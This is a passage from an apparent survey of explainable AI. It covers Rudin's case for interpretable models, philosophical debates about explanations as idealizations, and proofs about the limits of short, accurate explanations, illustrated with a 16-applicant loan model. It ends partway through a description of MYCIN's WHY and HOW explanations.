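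To find its list, CORELS looks for the model f that minimises

(share of training cases that f gets wrong) + λ × size(f)

where size(f) is the number of rules and λ is the accuracy that the user will give up to have one rule fewer. With λ at 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. This looks a lot like LIME's formula, which also adds a penalty for complexity to a measure of error. But LIME's error is the gap between the explanation and the bank's model, while the error here is the gap between the model and what people actually did. A shorter LIME explanation may misdescribe the model. A shorter rule list may predict less well, but it still describes itself exactly.

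### Whether simplicity costs accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. Her claim is strongest for data with meaningful columns, such as age or income, where complex models often do not perform significantly better than simple ones. The organisers of the FICO competition asked for a black box with an explanation attached, but Chen and colleagues' readable points tables did as well as the black boxes. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. Her team gained more by reading the results and correcting errors they noticed in the data, which suggests that interpretability can improve accuracy.

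Páez's *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* describes three more comparisons. Rule lists for predicting strokes were not much worse than a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. A checklist for deciding which defendants to release before trial used only age and previous failures to appear in court, but in a test on 165,000 cases it did as well as a random forest with 64 features. Its designers found the same method competitive in 22 other areas. But a decision tree for diabetes risk did worse than the random forest it was built to imitate. This last result is weaker evidence against Rudin because the tree was a surrogate for the forest, whereas the stroke and pretrial models learned directly from the data, as Rudin recommends.

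Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect accurate interpretable models. For any finite dataset, many different models may come close to the best accuracy. Researchers call this collection the Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one model that people can read. This is plausible but not guaranteed, and finding the readable model can be a very hard computational problem. The definition of "close" also matters, because losing one percentage point of accuracy means 10,000 more errors for a lender with a million applicants.

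The claim is much harder to defend for images, where a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has brought large gains there, and points to networks that classify a bird by comparing its head or throat with similar parts of training photographs. These were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from. A person can see which parts the network matched, but the network learned its own measure of similarity, which is not obviously readable. The claim is even harder to defend for language, because nobody has built a rule list that can translate a document or write a program.

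Whether an interpretable model can match a black box's accuracy varies a lot from case to case, and Rudin's policy proposals take some account of this. The stronger one would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions only where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker one would make organisations report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Either would require testing interpretable models in each case, which seems sensible.

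### Useful falsehoods in science

In a philosophical reply to Rudin, Sullivan (2024) points out in *SIDEs* that scientists do not usually conclude that an account cannot be trusted just because it is wrong somewhere. They often rely on idealizations, which are deliberate distortions in a model or theory. The London Tube map similarly straightens the lines and gets the layout of the tunnels wrong, which makes it easier for passengers to find their way.

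The standard scientific example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure P, volume V, quantity n and temperature T of a gas (R is a constant). The law treats the particles of a gas as if they did not interact, which is false. Physicists can correct it by adding terms:

PV = nRT × [1 + B(n/V) + C(n/V)² + …]

B and C depend on the temperature and on how the particles attract and repel each other. The extra terms almost vanish when the gas is thin, because n/V is small, but not at high pressure, where physicists need a different equation.

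The philosopher Michael Strevens takes the simple gas law, which ignores interactions between molecules, as a model of good idealization. On his view, an explanation should contain the factors that made a difference to the outcome, and it may distort only those that made none. A factor made no difference if the rest of the explanation still entails the outcome without it. Interactions in a thin gas meet this condition, so the explanation can leave them out. Omitting them also shows the reader that they do not matter here, which the longer equation obscures. So physicists keep the simple law even though they have a more accurate one.

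Sullivan contrasts this with a Dutch government model of nitrogen pollution from 2021. To save computing time, its designers assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. The model therefore overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the assumption was later dropped. In Strevens's terms, the designers had distorted a factor that made a difference to the question people were asking.

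The philosopher Will Fleisher argued in 2022 that LIME idealizes a black box much as the gas law idealizes a gas. As Sullivan summarises his reasons, LIME simplifies the model, flags the features that made a difference, and concentrates on the causal pattern behind the particular output. For our refused applicant, LIME might give weight to the missed payment and the low income and none to the other 21 features. This is literally false, since the network uses all 23. But if the other 21 barely affect the output for applicants like this one, setting their weights to zero is informative in the same way as ignoring the interactions between gas molecules. LIME's explanation would then be more than a rationalization, even though it does not match the model everywhere and computes its output differently.

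This is a good answer to the claim that any mismatch disqualifies an explanation, but it does not establish that LIME's explanations are good idealizations in practice. LIME may leave out a feature because it makes almost no difference, or because the user limited the explanation to two features. In the second case the missing feature may have been decisive, and the user can't tell from the explanation alone which case applies.

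### Sullivan's test

Sullivan similarly objects that Fleisher showed what methods like LIME aim at, but not whether they achieve it. Sullivan's proposal, SIDEs, is a procedure for separating successful idealizations from deceptive explanations. It has five parts, and an explanation fails if it falls short on any of them or if the parts do not fit together.

| Part | What researchers have to settle | A loan refusal explained with LIME |
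|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the explanation is for | Helping the applicant understand the refusal, or reverse it |
| Practice | How it distorts the model, and why that is justified | It drops features that make no difference |
| Ideals | The values behind the practice | Simplicity, and finding what made the difference |
| Rules | A test of whether the explanation lives up to them | Remove the dropped features and see whether the model still refuses |
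| User-facing explanation | Whether recipients understand its purpose and limits | The applicant knows that the letter simplifies |

The rules are the most technical part. Sullivan suggests three, writing b for the black box and e for the explanation model:

- **Map:** e(x) = b(x) for every input x, so the two models always give the same output.
- **Elimination:** b(X − Y) = b(X), where X is the full set of features and Y is any group of features that the explanation treats as irrelevant. The black box must give the same output without them.
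- **Prob:** one of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold t.

LIME and SHAP do not satisfy the map rule. In a comparison that Sullivan cites, even the best method only approached 85% agreement with the black box, and LIME often scored lower. LIME and SHAP might satisfy the prob version with a threshold of 0.8, but Sullivan doubts that 0.8 is high enough to say that a method has found what made the difference. The map rule is also an awkward standard for defenders of post-hoc explanation because, as Rudin says, a surrogate that passed it could replace the black box.

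The elimination rule avoids this difficulty because researchers can apply it to one output at a time. It also fits Strevens's account better. Sullivan knew of no experiment that had tested the rule, but other researchers had built models whose most important feature was not revealed by LIME and SHAP, which suggests that these methods would not reliably pass such a test.

A counterfactual explanation can mislead even when it is true. A bank may correctly tell an applicant that its model would have approved them at an income of £45,000, but choosing this counterfactual from among many others implies that income is what mattered. Sullivan argues that explaining a decision and advising people on how to change the next one can require different idealizations. Suppose the applicant's race made the largest difference. The applicant cannot change their race, so advice on what to change will omit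 it and hide the main reason for the refusal. That is acceptable only if the applicant knows that what they are getting is advice and not an account of the decision.

Advice also has to be right about the world. An explanation of the output can treat income and debts as independent if the model does, but advice to earn more requires a causal model of people's finances. According to a survey that Sullivan cites, most work on such advice does not try to supply one. Researchers also tend to evaluate the advice by asking whether users understand the model, when they should ask whether users could follow the advice.

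Sullivan concludes that the leading methods often fail as idealizations. This judgement is qualitative and based partly on experiments that others designed for other purposes. It also assumes that XAI researchers are attempting Strevens's kind of idealization, when they could be attempting another kind. Chemists, for example, use two incompatible models of the chemical bond because each captures something the other misses. An engineer might similarly combine LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals, but there is no agreed rule for weighing them when they conflict, and several explanations at once may only confuse a loan applicant.

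### Approximations without their limits

In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) compare methods like LIME to Newtonian physics, which is accurate enough for most engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. GPS, for example, would be too inaccurate if its designers ignored general relativity. Physicists know roughly where Newtonian physics stops working, but the three argue that recipients of AI explanations lack this kind of knowledge. An approximation explains something only to people who know where it is reliable, where it breaks down and where nobody has checked. For anyone else, it is at best incomprehensible and at worst misleading.

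An example adapted from Tim Miller shows how a linear explanation can fail. Suppose I think a creature is a bee because I have heard that it has six legs and four wings. If somebody corrects this to three wings, I will still think it is a bee, but one that has lost a wing. If they correct it to two, I may decide it is a fly. I would believe it is a spider only if I heard that it has eight legs and no wings. No single weight for "wings" can describe how my belief changes, because the effect depends on the size of the change and on the number of legs. A letter that attributes 15 percentage points of default risk to low income may have the same defect, and the applicant cannot tell whether it does.

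Approximations also involve a three-way trade-off between simplicity, the number of inputs covered and accuracy on those inputs. LIME stays simple by covering only a small region of inputs, but its explanations do not show the applicant where that region ends. Mittelstadt and colleagues found that XAI researchers generally avoided testing their approximations or working out where they hold. Mittelstadt's group would prefer explanations that people can question and use to contest a decision.

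Their objection is narrower than Rudin's, since a bank could in principle meet it by describing the region in which the weights hold. That description might work for engineers, but it could easily be longer than the weights themselves and harder for a loan applicant to follow.

### Understanding instead of explanation

If explanations must be true and accounts of black boxes cannot be, another option is to stop calling those accounts explanations. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, recommends that the field aim for understanding, which need not rest entirely on truths. An engineer who uses Newtonian physics to find out why a bridge collapsed surely understands the collapse, even though the theory is strictly false. Páez borrows the philosopher Catherine Elgin's phrase "true enough" for a model that departs from the truth only in ways that do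 not matter for the purpose at hand.

Mittelstadt and colleagues think XAI methods resemble scientific models, and take this as a reason for XAI researchers to look for a different approach. Páez agrees about the resemblance but thinks XAI should imitate scientific models. A good interpretative model has to fit the black box well enough, come with enough information about its limitations, and be comprehensible to its intended users.

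An account can be too false to explain anything. Páez discusses a counterexample from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, in which a homeowner believes that vandals burned down their house when the cause was faulty wiring. The homeowner clearly does not understand why the house burned down. Páez replies that such examples are too simple to guide us in machine learning, where nobody can give the full causal story. But the applicant who believes they were refused for having too many accounts, when the reasons were low income and a missed payment, is in much the same position as the homeowner. A standard of "true enough" has to exclude this case, which requires some measure of how far the account departs from the model.

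Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that true explanations of neural networks are possible. Suppose that some laws L and some facts E together entail an outcome, and so explain it in Hempel and Oppenheim's sense. Replacing L with a longer list of laws that jointly entail L makes the explanation harder to understand, but the outcome still follows, so it is still an explanation. In their view, complexity reduces understanding but does not affect explainability. They use "interpretation" to mean turning one explanation into a more understandable one, sometimes by approximation.

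Erasmus and colleagues seem to be right about the bank's network. Once trained, a network of this kind normally gives the same output for the same application, despite the randomness in training that Páez points to, so a true account of each refusal exists. But calling that account an explanation does not make it easier to read. The applicant still needs a shorter version and has to ask how accurate it is.

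If understanding is the goal, researchers need a way to tell it from the mere feeling of understanding. Kim (2018), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test*, notes that hypnosis would do if the aim were only to make cancer doctors trust an AI's predictions. Kim suggests judging an explanation by whether its audience can answer what-if questions correctly and consistently. The explanation must also be reasonably accurate, though not strictly true. In Kim's invented example, a bank refuses a Black applicant a mortgage, then submits ten equally qualified fake applications to its AI, which approves all five from white applicants and two of the five from Black applicants. The bank traces the difference to a correlation between names and poor neighbourhoods. The applicant has grasped the explanation if they can say that a whiter-sounding name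 would have made approval more likely. Because the right answers depend on what the model would do, a persuasive but false story should fail this test. But the test covers only the questions asked, and somebody has to decide how many correct answers are enough.

In the later paper on toy surrogate models, Páez also rejects the comparison between very simple surrogates of a whole model and Strevens's idealizations. An idealization of Strevens's kind has to identify the one set of factors that made the difference. The methods for building simple models can produce many equally accurate ones that use different features, and they cannot all be right about what made the difference. Rudin welcomes this abundance, which lets a bank choosing a model pick the most readable one, but it is a problem for a bank trying to explain a model it already has. Páez concludes that the value of such surrogates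 is that they help people use and manipulate the original. The problem may be less serious than Páez suggests, because the bank can still test the original model, changing one feature at a time, to see which surrogate uses the right features.

### From the model to the world

Unlike the gas law, which explains something about gases, LIME explains something about a model. People often also want to learn about the world from the model. Doctors may hope to learn from an accurate network what a disease looks like, and a regulator may hope to learn from a credit model why people default. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly accurate model does not justify drawing such conclusions about the world.

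Oh and Jin describe a chain, f ← h\* ← g\*, where f is the real phenomenon, h\* is a model that predicts it and g\* is an explanation of the model. Researchers check h\* by comparing its predictions with real outcomes, and g\* by comparing it with h\*. Neither check tests whether the model works the same way as the phenomenon. They support this with three cases.

The first example comes from real networks that detected a viral infection in chest X-rays. Saliency maps showed that the networks were relying partly on the left and right markers on the images. This explanation was faithful, since swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The markers predicted infection only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

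In the second case, testing at new hospitals does not help. Suppose that everywhere researchers can collect data, sick patients are positioned differently from healthy ones for their X-rays. A network that detects the position and one that detects the disease will make the same predictions on all of this data. To tell the two networks apart, researchers would need an X-ray of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one. They would have to create this case deliberately, which they could do only if they already suspected that position was the problem.

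The third case is hypothetical and removes all such errors. Two models predict the phenomenon perfectly on every possible input, but only one uses the same mechanism as the phenomenon. Both can have perfectly faithful explanations. A scientist with the first model would reach a true conclusion about the mechanism, while a scientist with the second would reach a false one from equally good evidence. Oh and Jin conclude that explanations can suggest hypotheses about the world, but that confirming them takes theory or experiments from outside the chain.

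The argument seems correct, and it also applies to Rudin's models. Anyone can read in the CORELS list that it predicts arrest for young men with no prior offences, but this does not show that being young and male causes arrests. Rudin makes the same point about predictive models in general. A refused applicant may not need to know what causes default to learn why the model refused them, but they do need to know something about those causes if the bank advises them on how to become a safer borrower.

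### Which premises are in dispute

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that a simple account of a complex model will be wrong about some inputs, and mathematicians have proved versions of this. Fleisher and Páez deny that such errors make an explanation untrustworthy. Sullivan agrees with them, but thinks many current explanations are untrustworthy anyway because they may distort things that matter. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that recipients cannot tell when an explanation is wrong, but think better testing and disclosure could partly correct this. Those who believe accuracy requires complexity reject Rudin's premise that a good interpretable model is usually available.

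Philosophers have shown that a partly false account can explain, but whether a particular one does has to be tested. Researchers need to remove the features that LIME ignored and see whether the bank's model still refuses the applicant. They also need to check whether applicants notice the explanation's limits, since there is evidence that misleading explanations can win people's trust. Finally, they need to measure, for each task, how much accuracy they would lose by using an interpretable model. If the loss is close to zero for consumer credit, the bank has little reason to use a black box, even if the philosophers are right that a partly false account could explain it.

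## What mathematical proofs show about short and accurate explanations

Proofs can show when a simple explanation of a complex model must be wrong and, for small models, how often it must be wrong. A model with four yes-or-no features is small enough to check every possible explanation by hand.

### Sixteen applicants

Suppose a bank's model approves a loan if the applicant has (steady income and low debt) or (a long credit history and no recent missed payment). The four features make 16 kinds of applicant, which we assume are equally likely.

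| | Long history, no missed payment | Long history, missed payment | Short history, no missed payment | Short history, missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Steady income, low debt** | Approve | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| **Steady income, high debt** | Approve | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| **Unsteady income, low debt** | Approve | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| **Unsteady income, high debt** | Approve | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

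Now suppose that an account of the model may mention only some of the features. If it mentions none, the best account is "refuse everyone", which matches the model on 9 of the 16 applicants. If it mentions only income, the best account is "approve if income is steady". This matches on 11, because the model approves 5 of the 8 applicants with steady income and refuses 6 of the 8 without it. The best account using any other single feature also matches on 11.

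The best explanation using only income and debt is "approve if income is steady and debt is low". It is right about all 4 applicants in the top row and 3 in each of the other rows, or 13 in total. Using income and credit history instead would get only 11 right.

Adding a third feature does not make the account more accurate. The two-feature account is wrong about three applicants, the ones below the top row with a long history and no missed payment. If the account also uses credit history, it can separate long histories from short ones. But in each of the lower rows, one of the two applicants with a long history gets a loan and the other does not. Changing the answer for such a pair corrects one error and creates another, so the number of correct answers stays at 13. Only the fourth feature, missed payments, separates the two applicants, and adding it raises the number to 16.

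| Features allowed | Best account | Applicants matched |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Refuse everyone | 9 |
| 1 | Approve if income is steady | 11 |
| 2 | Approve if income is steady and debt is low | 13 |
| 3 | The same | 13 |
| 4 | The model itself | 16 |

A rule that fits in one sentence doesn't need a shorter version, but the same thing can happen in a model with hundreds of features. Someone who adds features to an explanation one at a time may see no improvement and stop too early.

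### Exact explanations of single decisions

The model approves any applicant with steady income and low debt, whatever their history and payments. These two facts are a sufficient explanation, meaning a set of facts about the input that guarantees the output regardless of the rest of the input. Unsteady income and a short history together guarantee refusal, because each rules out one of the two routes to approval.

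Each of the 16 applicants has a sufficient explanation with only two features, though which two differs from one applicant to another. Everyone the model approves meets both conditions of at least one route, and everyone it refuses fails at least one condition of each route. So two features can explain any single decision exactly, even though no account limited to three features can describe the whole model.

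However, a sufficient explanation of a refusal does not necessarily tell the applicant how to get approved. The bank could truthfully tell an applicant who fails all four conditions that unsteady income and a short history guaranteed the refusal. But if the applicant fixed both, the model would still refuse them because of their debt and missed payment. This applicant's refusal also has four equally short explanations, and the bank has to choose one.

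A form with a fixed number of entries always has a sufficient explanation, because the whole form guarantees the output. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, prove that text and graphs such as molecules may have none. If a classifier correctly labels "great" as positive and "not great" as negative, no part of "great" can guarantee a positive label, because every part of it also occurs in "not great". They found such conflicts in nine of the ten datasets they examined, so no classifier that fits the labels in those nine can have sufficient explanations for all its outputs.

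### Explanations that usually hold

Unsteady income alone does not guarantee refusal, but the model refuses 6 of the 8 applicants who have it. This makes it a probabilistic sufficient explanation, which only has to make the output likely. For a model f, an input x and a set K of features, the quantity of interest is

Pr[ f(z) = f(x), given that z agrees with x on K ]

where z is a random input. A sufficient explanation has a probability of 1, and here the probability is 0.75.

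Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, tested short explanations that make a classifier's output likely rather than certain. They trained a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 5s in MNIST, a standard collection of 784-pixel images. For each of 50 test images, they searched for a few pixels that would make the output as predictable as possible, then sampled 10,000 images sharing those pixels. The output stayed the same about 99% of the time with ten pixels and 100% of the time, after rounding, with twenty. The chosen pixels were mostly in the upper half of the image, where the two digits differ. Longer explanations applied to far fewer images, because fewer images share twenty particular pixels than ten.

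Anchors, a method from the designers of LIME, was set to find pixels that would keep the output the same 95% of the time, but the pixels it chose did so only 66% of the time. Wang's group reached 86% with the same number of pixels.

They also compared the two kinds of explanation on census records, predicting income from 11 features. Guaranteeing the prediction took 4.3 features on average, while two features were enough to make it 95% probable. This looks like a good trade-off, although the probabilities depend on how well their statistical model of the data represents real inputs.

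We can also average this probability over all inputs to judge a set of features for the whole model. Koriche and Bounia (2026) call this average global relevance in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*. For our 16 applicants, income and debt have a relevance of 72%, and adding credit history raises it to 81%. Credit history does not correct any errors, but it is still useful because it shows where they can occur. Somebody who knows only income and debt can be certain about 4 applicants, while somebody who also knows the credit history can be certain about 10 and knows that each of the other 6 has a 50% chance of either outcome. Mittelstadt and colleagues found that explanations like LIME's lack this kind of information.

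### The cost of finding a short explanation

A short explanation may exist even if no one can find it. With 11 features there are 2,048 sets to try, and each additional feature doubles that number. Wang and colleagues dropped three features from the census records to make even the 11-feature search practical.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that finding the smallest sufficient explanation is easy for a perceptron, which compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold. One can rank the features by importance to the decision and check whether the top few are enough. The problem is NP-hard for decision trees, so a fast method that always worked would also solve thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. It is harder still for neural networks with several layers, where even checking whether a proposed explanation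 is sufficient is hard.

Giving up certainty makes explanations shorter but harder to find. To find an explanation that guarantees a decision tree's output, one can start with all the features and drop them one at a time, as long as the guarantee still holds. This quickly produces an explanation with no superfluous features, though not necessarily the smallest one. The method works because adding a fact never breaks a guarantee, but adding a fact can lower a probability. The model refuses 9 of our 16 applicants (56%), but only 3 of the 8 with steady income (38%), so mentioning a refused applicant's steady income makes the refusal look less likely. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proves that, unless P = NP, no fast method can always find a probabilistic explanation with no superfluous features. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*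 (2023) shows that even roughly estimating the size of the smallest explanation is NP-hard.

Explanations of a whole model are harder to make accurate, but in one respect they are easier to find. Koriche and Bounia give an algorithm that uses only the model's inputs and outputs to find a set of at most k features whose global relevance is close to the best possible. Its running time grows steeply with k but only moderately with the total number of features. The proof requires the features to vary independently, and features such as income and debt do not meet this condition.

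These results concern the worst case, so a particular bank's tree may still be easy to explain. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) warns against drawing immediate practical conclusions from such results, but suggests that the type of model matters greatly for producing explanations on a large scale. This partly supports Rudin's advice to choose the model with explanation in mind.

### The complexity gap theorem

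Counting features works for the 16 applicants, but a general proof needs a measure of simplicity that applies to any model. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses Kolmogorov complexity, which measures a function g by the smallest computer program able to compute it. K(g) is the number of bits in that program. Rao's complexity gap theorem concerns a model f and an explanation g that is meant to imitate it. If

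K(g) < K(f) − c

where c is a constant that depends only on the programming language, then f and g give different outputs for at least one input.

If g matched f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f. This is impossible, because that program is shorter than the shortest program for f.

The theorem is correct, but it follows almost directly from the definition. It shows only that the explanation is wrong in at least one case, which could be one applicant in a billion. K(f) is also not the size of the bank's software. A network with 500 adjustable numbers might have learned something very close to "refuse anyone with a recent missed payment", and a short explanation of it could be almost perfect.

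Rao also tries to show that the error can be large, using a function that assigns yes or no at random to every string of n bits. Writing this function down takes about 2ⁿ bits, one for each input. Rao claims that almost any explanation even slightly shorter than this must be wrong about at least a quarter of the inputs. This is false as stated. A program could store the right answers for three-quarters of the inputs and output "no" for the rest. It would be about 25% shorter and wrong about only an eighth of the inputs. Rao's argument does work for explanations up to about 18% of the full length, so random functions are hard to summarise, but a useful credit model is far from random.

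### Applicants who never occur

The theorem covers every possible input, including ones that no bank will ever see. Rao also claims that any explanation simpler than the model has an average error above zero over the inputs that do occur, but this is not true in general.

Suppose the bank lends only to recent graduates, none of whom has a long credit history, so eight of our 16 kinds of applicant never appear. The rule "approve if income is steady and debt is low" is then right about everyone who applies. Its average error is zero, even though it is simpler than the model and wrong about three of the kinds that never appear.

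The mistake is in the part of Rao's proof that deals with inputs of zero probability. Rao replaces f with a simpler function that agrees with f on all the inputs that occur, then claims that this function, plus a list of corrections for the remaining inputs, would describe f in fewer bits than K(f). But the corrections also take bits, and here they amount to the whole condition about history and missed payments. The result holds for the worst-case error. For a finite set of inputs, it also holds for the average error if every input has some chance of occurring.

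This gap helps people who write explanations, because real applicants do not include every combination of 23 features. Similarly, Rao proves that if data with 1,000 dimensions lie on a 10-dimensional surface, the length of explanation that suffices depends on the surface's 10 dimensions.

### Explanations of a small region

Rao also compares global explanations with local ones, which, like LIME's, only have to be accurate near one input. For a given length, the best local explanation is at least as accurate in the worst case as the best global one, because any global explanation can also be used locally. This argument does not show that the local explanation is more accurate.

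Another theorem is meant to show that local explanations can be much shorter. It assumes that the model's output changes by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs. The output then changes by at most δ within a distance of δ/L from our applicant, so "about 60% for everyone this similar" is accurate to within δ. This explanation is short, but it doesn't tell the applicant why the output is 60%.

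For larger neighbourhoods, Rao divides the space into small regions and gives each its own constant. Rao counts the bits needed to describe the neighbourhood's size but not those needed to store the constants. With 23 features, doubling the radius can multiply the number of regions by 2²³, or more than eight million. The theorem therefore supports very short local explanations only where the model's output hardly varies.

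### A claimed limit on regulation

From these results, Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error all at the same time. A regulator would have to limit how complex models can be, accept some error, or accept that people will not understand the models.

This is partly right, since a regulator can't reasonably demand a short and exact copy of every model, however complex. But the proof does not show that the error must be more than negligible. Its lower bound on the error is the smallest possible difference between two outputs. For a model that outputs probabilities, this may be a hundredth of a percentage point. For one that approves or refuses, the difference is as large as it can be but may affect only one possible applicant. The bound also does not grow with the model's complexity, although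 the proof assumes that it does.

Rao's remarks on finance have a similar weakness. Rao suggests that the length of an accurate explanation of a financial model must grow exponentially with the number of features. But the theorem Rao cites gives a length that is always enough, and a particular model may need much less. Chen and colleagues, for example, described a model with 23 features in a few small tables.

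Most importantly, Rao defines an explanation as a function that imitates the whole model. An applicant who asks why the bank refused them only wants that one decision explained, and two features are enough to give each of our 16 applicants an exact answer. Rao's practical advice, that regulators should state how much error they will accept and for what purpose, holds up better than the impossibility claim.

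### When the applicants change

An explanation that is accurate for today's applicants may be inaccurate for next year's. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) gives the example of an animal-recognition system whose explanations could reasonably ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia.

Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proves a theorem about such changes. Let f_W be the true pattern and f_E the explanation, and suppose that:

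- their average losses on the present population P differ by at most ε₀, where loss is a penalty for errors between 0 and B;
- there is a group A for which the explanation's loss exceeds the true pattern's by at least δ on average.

If a share λ of a new population comes only from group A and the rest resembles P, then the explanation's loss on that population exceeds the true pattern's loss by at least λδ − ε₀.

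The proof also works if the bank's model replaces the true pattern. The two-feature rule for our 16 applicants is wrong about three of them, or 19%. If half of next year's applicants are of these three kinds and the other half are like this year's, the rule will be wrong about 59% of them. The theorem guarantees only that the error will be at least 31%.

Li describes the result as showing that a small shift in the population is enough to expose an explanation as wrong. This is true only of small errors, because raising the error rate by 30 percentage points requires changing at least 30% of the population. Li also recommends a collection of explanations instead of a single one. That may help in practice, but the theorem also applies to any summary of the collection that is still wrong about some group.

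Some experimental evidence supports the general point. Dasgupta and colleagues split census records into two populations with different proportions of high earners. They measured consistency, which is how often people with the same explanation get the same output. Anchors was the most consistent of four methods in one population, at 0.93, and SHAP was the most consistent in the other, at 0.89. A bank would therefore need to retest its explanations whenever its customers change.

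### What feature attributions leave open

A refused applicant who sees that income contributed 40 points to their risk may assume that earning more would reduce it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this inference can be no better than guessing. Their theorem covers attribution methods with two properties, which SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have:

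- **Completeness:** the features' shares add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for a set of reference inputs, called the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the model merely adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's share depends only on its own function.

The simplest case is a model that uses only income. Suppose it gives the average applicant a 20% chance of default and our applicant 60%. Completeness requires income's share to be the difference, 40 points, whether predicted risk rises or falls with income at our applicant's level. So the applicant cannot tell from the number whether a small rise in income would help or hurt.

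The general proof extends this idea. For any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model that has both. They leave the model alone near the applicant and bend it further away until the attribution comes out as required. Suppose somebody uses the attribution to decide between two possible behaviours, such as "more income raises the risk" and "more income lowers it". Their specificity is the lowest chance of recognising the first behaviour in any model that has it, and their sensitivity is the same for the second. The theorem is

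specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 50% on both, and no method of reading the attribution can guarantee a better combination.

The theorem requires that the feature vary continuously around the applicant's value and that some of the baseline lie outside the region in question. It also requires a family of possible models rich enough to include functions made of straight pieces joined together. Ordinary neural networks meet this last condition. The theorem does not apply if the model is known to be linear, in which case most attribution methods work. For very small changes, the plain derivative is reliable even where SHAP is not.

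The theorem concerns what an attribution can guarantee when the reader knows nothing else about the model. Attributions might be more reliable on real networks than on the ones in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing, both on whether a feature should go up or down and on whether the output was sensitive to it. Derivatives and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

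Their remedy is to test the model directly. The applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help. To find out, the bank can change the income entry and run the model again, which takes a few dozen runs at most for one feature. SHAP's number is still a correct answer to a different question, how to divide the 40 points among the features.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. If two features carry nearly the same information, equally accurate models may rely on either. A faithful ranking may then change when the bank retrains its model, while one that stays the same will be wrong about some of the models. Leaving the two features unranked avoids this conflict. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) similarly finds that scoring groups of features avoids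 a problem with scoring correlated features individually.

### Program length and human difficulty

Several of these proofs measure how simple an explanation is, but none measures how hard it is for a person to understand. Rao treats Kolmogorov complexity as the least mental effort needed to understand a function, which is surely wrong. A program that approves applicant number n if the nth digit of π is even takes only a few lines, but nobody could apply it to applicant 40,000 in their head. A table giving the nearest branch for each of 5,000 postcodes needs a much longer program, yet anyone can look up their own postcode. Rao leaves finding measures that better fit human thinking to future research.

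A regulator also could not use Kolmogorov complexity as a general test, because no program can compute it for every function. Changing the programming language can alter it by up to a constant, which hardly matters for a huge model but could easily outweigh the difference between two rules as short as the ones for our 16 applicants.

Counting features is a closer but still rough measure of what people find difficult. Koriche and Bounia cite psychological research suggesting that people can handle only four or five interacting variables at once. They add that the number of values each feature can take also matters. Four yes-or-no features have 16 combinations, while four features with ten bands each have 10,000. These counts overstate the difficulty when the features do not interact, since a points table can have many bands and still require only addition. Only experiments with people can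 settle whether readers do better with shorter explanations.

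## Criteria for a good explanation, from expert systems to present reviews

The proofs measure length and error rate, which leave out much of what a reader needs from an explanation. Engineers discovered this in the 1970s and 1980s with expert systems, programs that solve problems by applying rules from human experts. People could read the rules, so accurate explanations were easy to produce, but users still found the explanations hard to follow. Attempts to help these users led to the first lists of criteria for a good explanation.

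### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

MYCIN, which Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s, diagnosed infections and recommended antibiotics. It worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism. It looked for rules that could do this, tried to establish whether their conditions held, and prompted the doctor for any information it could not infer.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives an example in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY instead of answering. MYCIN replies that this will help to determine the organism's category, and displays Rule 037. It has already established the organism's shape, its reaction to a laboratory stain and its oxygen needs. If the patient also did not catch the infection in hospital, under this rule there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that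 the organism belongs to a particular family of bacteria. When the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN replies that the category will help to identify the organism, and displays Rule 003. The doctor can also type HOW to ask where a fact came from. MYCIN had inferred the oxygen needs using Rule 027, but the doctor had supplied the stain result, so for that it answers "You said so" and cites question 11.

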